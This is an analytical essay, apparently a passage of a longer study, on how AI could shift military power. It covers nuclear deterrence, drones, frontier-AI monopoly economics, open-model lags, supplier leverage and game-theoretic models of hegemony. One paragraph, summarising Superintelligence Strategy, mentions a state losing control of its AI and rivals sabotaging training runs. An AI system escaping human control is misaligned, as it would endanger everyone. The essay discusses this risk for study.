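With invented values of I = 10 and L = 1,000, an opponent of the ten-weapon state would need to gain about 8,400 for an attack to be worthwhile when s is 20%, but only about 240 when s is 2%. Even at 2%, the attacker would need to gain nearly a quarter of what it risks losing, so the small arsenal would still deter many attacks. If the state had 100 weapons and s were still 2%, the attacker would need to gain about 6,600.

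AI could lower s in more than one way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence may make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons could quickly destroy them or the systems that command them. Governments would be slow to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building the first submarine of its Columbia class in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI leads to a new way of tracking submarines before then, the United States couldn't quickly replace the fleet.

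Better interception looks less dangerous to a small arsenal than better surveillance. If a small state fires ten missiles, the missile formula gives six interceptors per missile to cut the expected number of arrivals to 0.01 when each interceptor works 70% of the time, or three if AI raises that rate to 90%. A rich state might pay for the 60 or 30 interceptors this requires, but the small state could respond with more missiles or convincing decoys, each of which would require at least three more interceptors. Surveillance that locates the missiles lets the opponent destroy them before launch, when they are easiest to hit.

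Extra weapons also help less if they are vulnerable to the same threat. A new sensor that can find one submarine can probably find every submarine of the same design, so building more of those submarines would not restore the deterrent. A state could spread its weapons among submarines, trucks and aircraft, but it would pay a separate fixed cost for each, which large states can afford more easily. A state still trying to build its first bomb also has to hide the programme. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats proliferation as an arms race over visibility, and better detection would add the cost of concealment to F.

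### Torpedo boats and autonomous drones

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review examines whether autonomous weapons will favour insurgents or the armies that fight them, but doesn't offer a forecast. It objects to analysts who assume that cheaper technology favours the poorer side, though it accepts that roadside bombs and AK-47s helped poorer forces. It lists several questions that an analyst would have to answer before judging which side benefits.

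How much a rich army gains from its larger budget depends partly on how fast the value of extra drones diminishes. If 20 autonomous drones are less than ten times as useful in a firefight as one, the army gains less. According to the article, the value of extra drones probably doesn't diminish as fast as that of extra nuclear weapons.

Another question is whether the weapons will work for people with few resources. Drones that hunt through a city have to navigate and choose targets while an enemy tries to fool them. Insurgents could download a model, but fine-tuning it for combat may require data that only armies have. They may also struggle to make or smuggle good components in large numbers, and a workshop or convoy may give them away. These problems raise F in the viability condition. But insurgents may tolerate errors that a democratic government would not, and a state's tanks and public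 buildings are easier for software to recognise than fighters who hide among civilians.

Autonomous systems also have uses other than killing. Cheap drones that watch roads and analyse their own video could expose smugglers and ambushes. According to the article, this would help regular armies more than insurgents, because insurgents depend on hiding while governments operate in the open. Machines would also let a foreign army keep more of its soldiers out of danger.

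The article's most useful historical case for countermeasures is the torpedo boat of the late nineteenth century. Torpedo boats were small, fast and cheap compared with the battleships they could sink. Some strategists, especially in the French Jeune École, thought the boats would end the dominance of naval powers such as Britain. They expected each boat to offset a great deal of enemy spending, which here means a very high d. Navies responded with torpedo nets, hull bulges that absorbed explosions, and fast-firing guns. They also built destroyers, which used speed and small size against the torpedo boats. The large navies could therefore buy both protection and their own version of the cheap weapon.

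The same could happen with drones if the only effective defence against a swarm is a laser or similar weapon mounted on a vehicle or at a base. Insurgents could rarely use one without giving away their position. An army could use one to protect its troops and keep sending drones against the insurgents. If no defence works well, the article suggests, foreign governments may keep their soldiers away but still attack with drones from a distance.

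## Whether AI-enabled force is a natural monopoly

The torpedo boat strengthened several large navies because each could afford destroyers. If only one country had been able to pay for them, it might have gained control of the sea. Whether AI could put one country or company in that position depends partly on whether AI-enabled force is a natural monopoly.

Economists test for this by asking whether costs are subadditive. If C(q) is the cost of producing q units, one producer is cheaper than two whenever

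C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

With the cost function F + cq, two producers together spend 2F + c(q₁ + q₂), while a single producer spends F + c(q₁ + q₂), saving F. This saving becomes a smaller share of total cost as output grows. If F = 100 and c = 1, replacing two producers with one cuts the cost of 20 units from 220 to 120, but the cost of 10,000 units only from 10,200 to 10,100.

Subadditive costs don't guarantee a monopoly, because rivals may be able and willing to pay the fixed cost F anyway. In the earlier contest between two equal rivals for a prize of 100, each expected to gain 25 after paying for its weapons but before paying F, so both would keep competing as long as F was no more than 25. If F is 10, both compete even though the second arsenal wastes 10.

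Whether an industry is a natural monopoly also depends on capacity. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls in the world, so a second factory would be a waste. But if people wanted more balls than the first factory could make, another firm might be able to build the second one as cheaply as the first firm could. Data centres also run out of capacity, but a trained model doesn't, because copying it costs almost nothing. Training is therefore much closer to a natural monopoly than running models is.

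### The argument for a single supplier

For AI to give one supplier a monopoly of the most advanced force, four things have to be true:

1. Frontier AI is expensive to develop and cheap to use.
2. Military strength depends on having frontier AI.
3. Rivals can neither earn back the cost of developing it nor avoid paying it.
4. The leader can stay ahead.

Few people dispute AI's cost structure. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the average computing cost per query would keep falling as a system answered more queries. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that one model can do many kinds of work after fine-tuning, which costs less than the original training. An army that has a model for finding software flaws can adapt it to plan fuel deliveries without paying for the original training again.

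Frontier AI matters more in some kinds of warfare than in others. Small models can already pick out targets for drones, while the best models have a clear lead in cyber operations. A monopoly on frontier AI would therefore cover only part of warfare, and a rival with 10,000 ordinary attack drones could still use them.

Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration is mostly about whether rivals can earn back the fixed cost. As that cost grows, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. Suppose customers together pay 10 a year more than it costs to run the models, and each company has to spend F = 2 a year on development. At most five companies can break even. If F grows 3.5-fold a year while the 10 from customers only doubles, the market can support two companies after one year and one after two. If both grow 3.5-fold a year, it can still support five. Korinek and Vipra think it is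 unclear whether development costs or expected profits will grow faster.

They also say that a company with better models than its competitors can use them to develop the next generation sooner, which may widen its lead each time. They add that this works only as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

The AI market at first moved away from monopoly. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place in a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. The original GPT-4 was by then more than a year and a half old, so the 16 had not necessarily reached the frontier, but xAI's rise shows that a rich newcomer could get close. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic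 overtook it.

Narechania also expected the leader's user data to improve its models, which would attract more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on user data. Weapons may be an exception, because drone flights over a battlefield produce pictures of real camouflaged targets. The army that flies the most could therefore also end up with the best targeting software.

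### Cheaper followers

The first of Goldstein and Salib's two main replies to the argument from costs is that development is cheap relative to the market. They put the training of GPT-4 at about $100 million and mention speculation that GPT-5 cost $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and perhaps $5 billion in running costs. The remaining $8 billion would pay for eight $1 billion training runs. However, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training runs. If all of that counts as F, the $8 billion covers it only once. Other companies' revenue leaves room for more competitors, but far fewer than the price of a single training run suggests.

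Their second reply is that followers can match the frontier about six months later for a fraction of the cost, for two reasons. Researchers have estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a company with far less of it need not be far behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) supports the second reason: in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Z.ai still produced the best open-weight model for cyber operations in 2026.

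The size of the follower's discount is less certain. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in late 2024 for just over $5 million. It was far better than GPT-4, which was about 21 months old by then. If costs halve every eight months, they fall by 84% in 21 months but by only about 40% in six. A follower who is six months behind and pays much less than 60% of the leader's cost must therefore be saving money in other ways, such as skipping the leader's failed experiments or copying its outputs.

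The $5 million also excludes what DeepSeek spent on research. Goldstein and Salib concede this but argue that others can now build on that research without repeating it. That is true for building a model as good as V3, but keeping up requires new research every year, and MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million on computing for such research. Many states could afford that, but a small polity usually couldn't and would depend on someone else publishing a model.

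### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of the gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another, by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Date | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
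| May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber operations (UK institute) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber operations (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

These figures fit Goldstein and Salib's six months fairly well, but they may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The measurements also cover only models that outsiders can test, so an army with early access to an unreleased model would have a longer lead.

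Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic rich. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that open models are always catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. These claims can both be true, in which case an army can download older abilities but has to deal with the leading developer to get the newest ones.

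### What six months are worth in war

A six-month lead gives a company about six months of high prices, but a war could be over in less time than that. The military value of the lead depends on how quickly AI improves weapons. Suppose the effectiveness of a unit doubles at a steady rate and a follower is always six months behind. Under Lanchester's square law, where strength is effectiveness times the square of numbers, the follower can make up for the lag only with a larger force.

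| Effectiveness doubles every | One leading unit is worth | Force the follower needs to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 older units | 1.2 times as many units |
| 6 months | 2 older units | 1.4 times as many |
| 3 months | 4 older units | 2 times as many |
| 6 weeks | 16 older units | 4 times as many |

The followers can therefore stay the same number of months behind while their military disadvantage grows, so the speed of progress matters as much as the length of the lag. There is some evidence that progress has sped up.

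In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A competitor six months behind OpenAI would have trailed by 0.011 at the old rate and would trail by 0.078 at the new one.

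The acceleration may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, which would make the steep fall a one-off catch-up.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Broader indices show no sudden acceleration like the one in the loss data. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's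 researchers that differences in how well models use additional output could explain the mismatch.

OpenAI's figures cover only OpenAI, so they don't show whether its followers sped up too. A reaction quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power. If that is right, a follower that learned the new methods could catch up without buying ten times as many chips, and the leader's position would depend heavily on keeping those methods secret.

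### Copying, secrecy and chips

Distillation is the cheapest way to follow a leader closely. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to do this. The US government has accused Chinese companies of copying American models in this way. The low costs of a follower that relies on distillation depend on the leader continuing to sell access to its models.

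The leader could stop selling its model to prevent copying, but that would be expensive. Suppose a model costs F = 10 a year to develop and earns 9 a year more than it costs to run. A government that wants the model for its armed forces then has to pay only 1 a year if the model is sold, but the full 10 if it is kept off the market. The government could instead allow sales only to trusted customers, which would bring in part of the revenue and make copying harder.

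Open-weight models also depend on companies choosing to publish them. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its first Llama model in 2023 because it had started late, and publishing a model that was clearly behind the frontier was the only way to matter in the market. A company that catches up no longer has this reason to publish. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored within three points of the best closed models. Meta sold access to it and did not publish its parameters. Other followers may keep publishing, but a small polity can't count on the gap staying at six months if the followers it relies on catch up.

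A government can also slow followers down by restricting their access to chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to AI models and agree that the market for chips looks more concentrated. A follower that copies a model still needs chips to run it, and an army with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many agents on the same model. Copying removes most of the fixed cost F, but the follower still has to pay the marginal cost c, which a chip embargo raises.

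### States are not competing firms

In Goldstein and Salib's ping-pong example, nobody builds the second factory because the two firms would cut their prices until neither could recover its investment. Governments don't compete on price to sell their armed forces to each other's citizens, and a second frontier AI system gives a government independence from the owner of the first.

Suppose a country that relies on a foreign system has a 2% chance each year of being cut off in a crisis, in which case it would lose the equivalent of 1,000. Its expected loss is 20 a year. If its own system costs F = 15 a year, building one is sensible as insurance, even though it duplicates an equally good system. The number of suppliers then depends both on how many the market can support and on how many governments have budgets above F and are sufficiently afraid of being cut off.

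A state with a six-month lead might also bomb a rival's data centre or blockade its port, which a company cannot legally do. It could then make a temporary lead last by stopping others from catching up. Goldstein and Salib's reply assumes that followers are free to catch up, which is reasonable in a market where courts enforce the law. But followers could also try to sabotage the leader's data centres, which are large and few.

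Another difference is that courts and regulators can restrain a commercial monopolist. If one company can supply electricity most cheaply, a government can let it have the whole market and control its prices. No authority above the states could regulate a monopolist of military AI this way, so other states would have to accept its terms, pay for their own system or try to take the monopoly away.

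A monopoly in the supply of force also differs from hegemony. One company could get rich selling the best AI to every army in the world, and the balance of power might hardly change. The company becomes a military power when it starts choosing between its customers. Severini's *War by Other Means* (2026) describes how hard both Ukraine and Russia have worked to keep their access to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

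### Renting force from abroad

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that depends on AI imported from a foreign monopolist. The paper covers the civilian economy, but the pricing works the same way for an army. The supplier can charge for each use, which raises the customer's marginal cost c, and for access, which raises its fixed cost F. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other.

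Suppose a small state uses a rented model ten times, and each use is worth 4 more than the same work by a model it could download. The supplier can charge up to 40 extra, either as 4 per use or as a single access fee. If a regulator capped the extra charge at 1 per use, the supplier could still add an access fee of 30. But if followers improve their open-weight models until the rented one is worth only 1 more per use, the supplier can charge no more than 10 extra in total, even if the state never uses a follower's model. Access fees are hardest on the smallest customers. A state that needed the model only five times would gain 20 from renting it, so it would not pay a fee of 40.

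A monopoly supplier's power to refuse service is often a bigger problem than the price it charges. Severini notes that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, denied Ukraine the use of Starlink in the waters around Crimea. Ukraine was fighting for survival and had no comparable alternative.

In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI by a much stronger customer, the US Department of War, in a disagreement over autonomous weapons. According to Severini, the government imposed a sanction and a legal dispute followed, yet American forces kept using Anthropic's model Claude during strikes on Iran. The supplier's objection did not stop the Pentagon, at least in the short run, but a small foreign customer has fewer ways to resist because it cannot sanction an American company very effectively or compel it to keep a service running.

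OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete on price, so a small state can switch between them if one raises its fees. Switching offers less protection against the American government, because all three companies are subject to American law. When Washington restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign customers could still use Anthropic's competitors, but a wider order would have cut off access to those too. To protect itself against a government, a state needs suppliers in more than one country or a model on its own computers.

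A downloaded model is a useful reserve because a state that loses access to the frontier model can fall back on it and lose only the difference in capability between the two. This works only if the state already has the chips, has trained people to use them and has tested its weapons with the older model. These preparations cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so a government with a tight budget will be tempted to skip them.

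### Companies with military power

Severini argues that as machines replace soldiers, military power is passing to the companies that make and maintain them. Korinek and Vipra similarly worry that control of the market for much more capable AI could become political power on an unprecedented scale. How far power has shifted to a company depends on whether the government can replace that company.

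Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, an American military AI programme, changed who got the contract but didn't stop the project. The programme began as a $70 million contract, with $9 million for Google. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested. According to Severini, Palantir took over, the programme grew to $1.5 billion, and Palantir did nearly $800 million of the work.

SpaceX was in a stronger position during the Iran war. It haggled with the Pentagon over which subscription was needed to control unmanned munitions, and Severini reports that the cost of each drone doubled in the middle of the fighting. In the terms used here, the communications supplier doubled c for a weapon it did not make. Cheap drones do little to protect an army from such price increases if they all depend on one network.

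A supplier can also become harder to replace after it wins a contract. Palantir stations its own engineers with its customers, and Severini argues that as the software becomes more complex, only the company understands it well enough to change or even audit it. A new supplier would have to acquire the same knowledge, which is a fixed cost of switching. An army that chose among five competing companies may therefore face a monopolist a few years later.

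Governments could respond by nationalising the company. Severini calls this option illusory because the company's value lies in its ability to keep innovating, and he doubts that many of Anthropic's staff would stay if the US government seized it. His argument is stronger for a long arms race than for a short war, because the existing models would still work after a seizure. If development stopped and followers were six months behind, the government would have about six months before anyone could download something as good. The threat of seizure alone may also make a company cooperate.

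A small state that rents its AI from abroad can't make this threat. It could seize a data centre on its own territory, but the company could delete the model remotely, and the state still wouldn't get the next version.

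## Whether repeated conflict ends in one dominant power

A state with the best AI system might win its next war but never dominate the world, because it would have to keep winning. Suppose five states have 20 units of force each, decisiveness is m = 2, and one state fights the other four in turn. Its chance of beating all four depends heavily on what happens between the fights.

| Invented assumption | Chance of beating all four |
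|---|---|
| The winner gains nothing and stays at 20 units | 6% |
| The winner adds each loser's whole force to its own | 34% |
| The winner needs half of each gain to hold the conquered territory | 24% |
| The winner keeps everything, but the remaining three unite after its first victory | 15% |

A contest success function models a single fight. A theory of hegemony also requires assumptions about how much a state's gains add to its later strength, how many resources it takes to hold conquered territory, and how other states respond. AI could change each of these. A victory adds less to the winner's strength if the loser's programmers flee and its AI supplier deletes the models, but automated surveillance could reduce the resources needed to hold conquered territory.

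### When competition without a ruler lasts

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, models rivals who divide their resources between production and fighting, with no authority above them. His examples range from international struggles over resources to gang wars in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights between elephant seals. He regarded such anarchy as a fragile order that lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and the rivals' incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it gives way to formless disorder, which he called "amorphy", or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

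Whether a larger rival's lead grows or shrinks depends on the decisiveness of conflict, m. In a simple example, two rivals hold 60 and 40 units of land, spend the same share of their income on arms, and redivide the land every year by the ratio formula. If m = 0.5, the larger rival's advantage shrinks from 1.5:1 to 1.2:1 after one year and 1.1:1 after two. If m = 2, it grows to 2.3:1, then 5:1, then 26:1. The dividing line is m = 1, but as m approaches 1 from below, small differences in arms spending produce increasingly large differences in land. A rival that spends a 10% larger share of its income on arms than the other eventually holds 1.1 times as much land if m = 0.5, and 2.4 times as much if m = 0.9.

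Hwang's estimate of m is below 1 for seventeenth-century battles and well above it for the Second World War. If the second estimate also held for whole wars, one power should have become dominant after 1945. Two superpowers emerged instead, so either battles are more decisive than wars or something outside the formula, such as nuclear deterrence, kept either from defeating the other.

The income condition matters for AI because a recurring fixed cost, F, acts as a minimum income for competing. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100 with m = 1, two equal rivals each keep 25 after paying for weapons, three each keep 11, and four each keep 6. With F = 5, four can afford to compete, but with F = 20 only two can. The others would drop out of the contest at the frontier, though they might survive by falling back on cheaper weapons.

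Hirshleifer treats each rival as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, treats each rival as a group whose members decide individually how much to contribute, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Competition in this model remains stable even when m is above 1 and members need high incomes. This is probably because members of a large group have to share whatever it conquers, so each has little reason to fight, and a group that doubles in size doesn't double its effort. Hausken also finds, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, that as groups grow, fighting within them increases relative to fighting between them.

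In Hausken's model, the balance between groups becomes less stable as decisiveness (m) rises and when groups differ in fighting efficiency. Fewer groups can coexist as m rises and as fighting gets cheaper. AI could increase decisiveness, widen the differences in efficiency and make fighting cheaper. It could also weaken the stabilising force, free-riding within groups, because drones don't leave the fighting to each other. A government that fights with machines still has to persuade people to pay taxes, but otherwise it is closer to the single decision-maker in Hirshleifer's model, where high decisiveness leads to breakdown.

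### Outsiders

*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) models two societies that compete for land while outsiders interfere from behind barriers that protect them from conquest. At most one piece of land changes hands in each period. A society's chance of losing land depends on its force ratio, which is the sum of its own power and the outsiders' strength, divided by the sum of its opponent's power and the outsiders' strength. The chance is substantial below a certain ratio and falls very steeply above it.

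A hegemon's opponent has no land and therefore no power. If the hegemon's power is 100 and the outsiders' strength is A, the ratio is (A + 100)/A. The table assumes that the threshold is 5, that the chance of losing land is 10% when the ratio is below the threshold, and that each point above the threshold divides this chance by 10.

| Outsiders' strength, A | Force ratio | Hegemon's chance of losing land in a period |
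|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 | 6 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 1 in 10 |

Doubling the outsiders' strength from 10 to 20 makes the hegemon 100,000 times more likely to lose land, although it is still five times as strong. The first loss matters most, because rebels who hold one piece of land have a good chance of taking another. When outsiders are weak, the model therefore spends most of its time in hegemony, usually under the society with the most power per unit of land.

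Levine and Modica find that a single state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, and ancient Egypt for 87% of a 1,617-year period. India and post-Roman Europe are the main exceptions, and both had outsiders who were hard to reach. These outsiders had small populations. Scandinavia had about 5% of continental Europe's population and England about 8%, while Mongolia had less than 0.5% of China's. The Mongolian figure is for 1820, though, and their later paper argues that much of Mongolia's population had left with Genghis Khan's armies six centuries earlier.

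### Who has a reason to attack

The later paper, *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022), models who makes the decisions within each of the two societies. In an inclusive society, the commercial elite decides and pays the military elite little. In an extractive society, the military elite decides and takes a lot for itself. The system can be in any of five states: a hegemony of either type, or a balance of power between two inclusive societies, two extractive societies, or one of each.

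In a balance of power, the ruling elite of either society may attack. Under a hegemony, only the occupied society can start a conflict, by rebelling. Outsiders never start a conflict in this model, but they improve a rebel's chances and reduce an invader's.

Suppose a military elite takes 1 from each unit of land in an extractive society and 0.1 in an inclusive one. Conquering a neighbour gains the generals another 1 but gains the merchants nothing, because the tribute goes to their generals and they still pay 0.1. But the merchants pay 1 if someone conquers them, so they have good reason to defend themselves. An inclusive hegemony collapses easily, since the occupied merchants would gain 0.9 from a successful revolt and the occupying merchants would lose nothing by letting them go.

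In Levine and Modica's model, when serious conflicts are rare, an extractive hegemony lasts if outsiders are weak, and a balance of power lasts if they are strong. The type of balance depends on fortifications. Behind a good wall, a few defenders do almost as well as many, so the merchants' willingness to fight hard adds little and two extractive societies survive. Once cannon can break the wall, defence takes constant effort, so the merchants' motivation matters and two inclusive societies can survive. The paper's formulas imply that they survive only if their military elites take less than about 38% of what they would take in an extractive society.

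Levine and Modica compare these predictions with 15 periods in the history of India, China and Europe, and 14 fit. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, where strong outsiders should have prevented hegemony but did not. Levine and Modica classified the periods themselves, using patchy population data, and only 12 fit if doubtful cases are read in the least favourable way. They also say the model stops applying in the sixteenth century. An outsider protects the balance of power only if it has something to fear from a hegemon, and the Europeans, who then became powerful outsiders to the rest of the world, had no reason to prevent hegemony elsewhere. In the nineteenth century they fought to preserve it in China.

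In AI-enabled warfare, a computer network whose flaws have all been found and fixed resembles a walled city, because extra defenders add little. Drone defences that need new designs every few months resemble a city in the age of cannon. By this reasoning, if strong outsiders existed, a constant race between drones and countermeasures would suit commercial societies better than a cheap, finished defence. A small polity might still prefer the finished defence because it could not afford the race.

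### Technologies that reward the richer side

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models many rulers in a network of kingdoms. A ruler can attack any neighbour, and the winner takes all the loser's resources and borders. The technology of war is "rich rewarding" if the richer side can expect to gain from a fight. Under the ratio formula, this happens when m is above 1. If rulers with 60 and 40 units fight when m = 2, the richer one wins 69% of the time, so it ends up with 69 of the 100 units on average. When m = 0.5, the richer ruler averages only 55, so the poorer ruler can expect to gain instead.

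Whether a ruler gains by waiting also depends on decisiveness. Suppose a ruler with 40 units has two neighbours with 30 each. The ruler can attack them one after the other, or let them fight and then attack the winner, who will have 60.

| Decisiveness | Chance of beating both in turn | Chance of beating the winner later |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 32% | 45% |
| m = 2 | 54% | 31% |

When the technology rewards the richer side, a ruler who waits faces a larger enemy later. While at least three rulers remain, even the weakest attacks a neighbour as soon as it can, and the fighting ends when one ruler holds every kingdom it can reach through the network. In the version published in 2021, Dziubinski and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the rise of the first Chinese empire.

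If m is below 1, peace is possible because every ruler fears that a first war would lead to more wars until only one ruler is left. In the calculations, peace is more common when rulers have similar resources. But if one ruler becomes rich enough, all the others want to fight for its kingdom, and the result is again hegemony. A country that gathers most of the world's AI capacity could therefore become a target even if the stronger side wins only slightly more often than the weaker one.

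Rulers in this model attack if doing so raises their average holdings, however great the risk. In the table, a ruler with 40 units accepts a 46% chance of losing everything because attacking raises its average holdings to 54. Real governments are usually more cautious, and Dziubiński and colleagues note that aversion to risk works like an additional cost of war. Their basic model also leaves out rebellion, so a conquered kingdom is as useful to its new ruler as it was to the old one. In Levine and Modica's models, hegemonies end through rebellion.

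The result changes if war destroys resources. If a war destroys more than half of the two sides' combined resources, no ruler wants to attack a poorer one. With smaller losses, very poor states are still not worth attacking, so a poor state that lies between two richer ones can protect them from each other. In one example, rulers with 10 and 9 units have a small state between them, m is 16, and each war destroys 20% of the resources involved. The small state keeps the peace if it has less than about 1.8 units. Above that, one of its neighbours has a reason to attack it. This protection lasts only while the larger rulers have no other route to each other. Dziubiński and colleagues allow for "virtual" links created by new military and transport technology, and long-range drones and cyberattacks would be such links.

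Such links could also help defenders combine. If m is high and all rulers can form alliances freely, a hegemon emerges only when one ruler has more than half of all resources. If allies must be neighbours, a smaller share can be enough. In a row of nine states, with 5 units in the middle state and 1 in each of the others, the middle state has only 38% of the total. But it separates the other states into two groups of four, and it can defeat each group in turn. If all eight could combine, they would have 8 units and could stop it. A shared AI model and remotely operated drones would let states that don't border each other cooperate, though the drones would still have to get to the battlefield.

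### Who could still be an outsider

In 2013, Levine and Modica thought the oceans made it unlikely that either the United States or China would establish a world hegemony. They hoped the United States would play England's old role and prevent any one power from dominating Eurasia. Oceans still make occupation expensive, because a robot army needs ships, fuel and repairs. But oceans protect much less against software that can shut down a power grid, and a state with such software might overrule others without invading them.

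Population may also become a poorer measure of an outsider's strength. Levine and Modica compare populations because they assume that neighbours in close contact have similar military technology. If machines do most of the fighting, comparing budgets, factories and chips would be more useful. Scandinavia's 5% suggests that an outsider could have far fewer machines than the hegemon and still matter, as long as the hegemon could not reach them.

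The best candidates for an outsider today are states with nuclear arsenals that could survive a first strike. They can arm a hegemon's opponents, and invading these states would be extremely dangerous. This protection would weaken if AI made submarines and mobile missiles easy to find. Taiwan's chip factories give it great influence over everyone's AI, but a large neighbour can reach them, so Taiwan lacks the one-way barrier an outsider needs. Hackers and insurgents with downloaded models are hard to find, but they could rarely provide the kind of help the French fleet gave the American revolutionaries.

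### Dominance through faster growth

An actor could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. If two countries start at equal size, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first is about ten times as large after ten years. With m = 2, it would then win 99% of contests between them, and the smaller country might give in without fighting. Levine and Modica's 2013 model can't represent dominance through faster growth, because it has no continuing growth.

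*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how growth could speed up that much. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but by the paper's estimate, the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two totals are similar, further AI growth would make total research effort grow far faster, and the paper's forecast is a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a country six months behind would lack technology that now takes five years to develop.

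Research that relies on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up most, while slow or expensive experiments would limit the gains in other fields. A leader might therefore pull ahead in cyber operations well before it had a new generation of submarines or missile defences.

Faster growth leads to dominance only if others can't copy it. If two countries grow by 30% a year and one is six months behind, the leader stays 14% larger. To become ten times larger, the leader would have to keep its methods secret or control something the follower needs, such as chips.

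Other countries can also try to attract the industry itself. In *Tariffs and Technological Hegemony*, Fornaro and Wolf (2025) model clusters of high-tech firms that earn extra profits for their host countries. A tariff on high-tech imports can move innovation and these profits to the country that imposes it. The rest of the world loses more than that country gains, and the tariff can backfire if it is badly designed or other countries retaliate. Competition for technological leadership can therefore shrink the economies that fund it, even without a war.

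### Whether rivals would act first

Growth reverses the incentives to wait. Suppose a leader has 60 units of force, a follower has 40, and m = 2. The follower would win a war today 31% of the time. If the leader's force doubles while the follower's stays the same, that chance drops to 10%. The leader does better by waiting, and a follower that expects an eventual war does better by fighting now. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe earlier arguments that weak states may go to war because they fear their position will get worse, but don't think these arguments fully explain such wars.

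Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would sabotage a state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost all intellectual tasks. A state that succeeded might gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to cancel out other states' nuclear deterrents and decide their fate. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed, by methods that range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

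Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on several guesses. If a rival thinks a project has a 10% chance of producing a monopoly that would leave it 1,000 worse off, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing that, attacking reduces its expected loss by 50. The attack is worthwhile only if the rival expects to lose less than that from retaliation. If it puts the chance of a monopoly at only 1%, the reduction is 5, and it probably won't attack.

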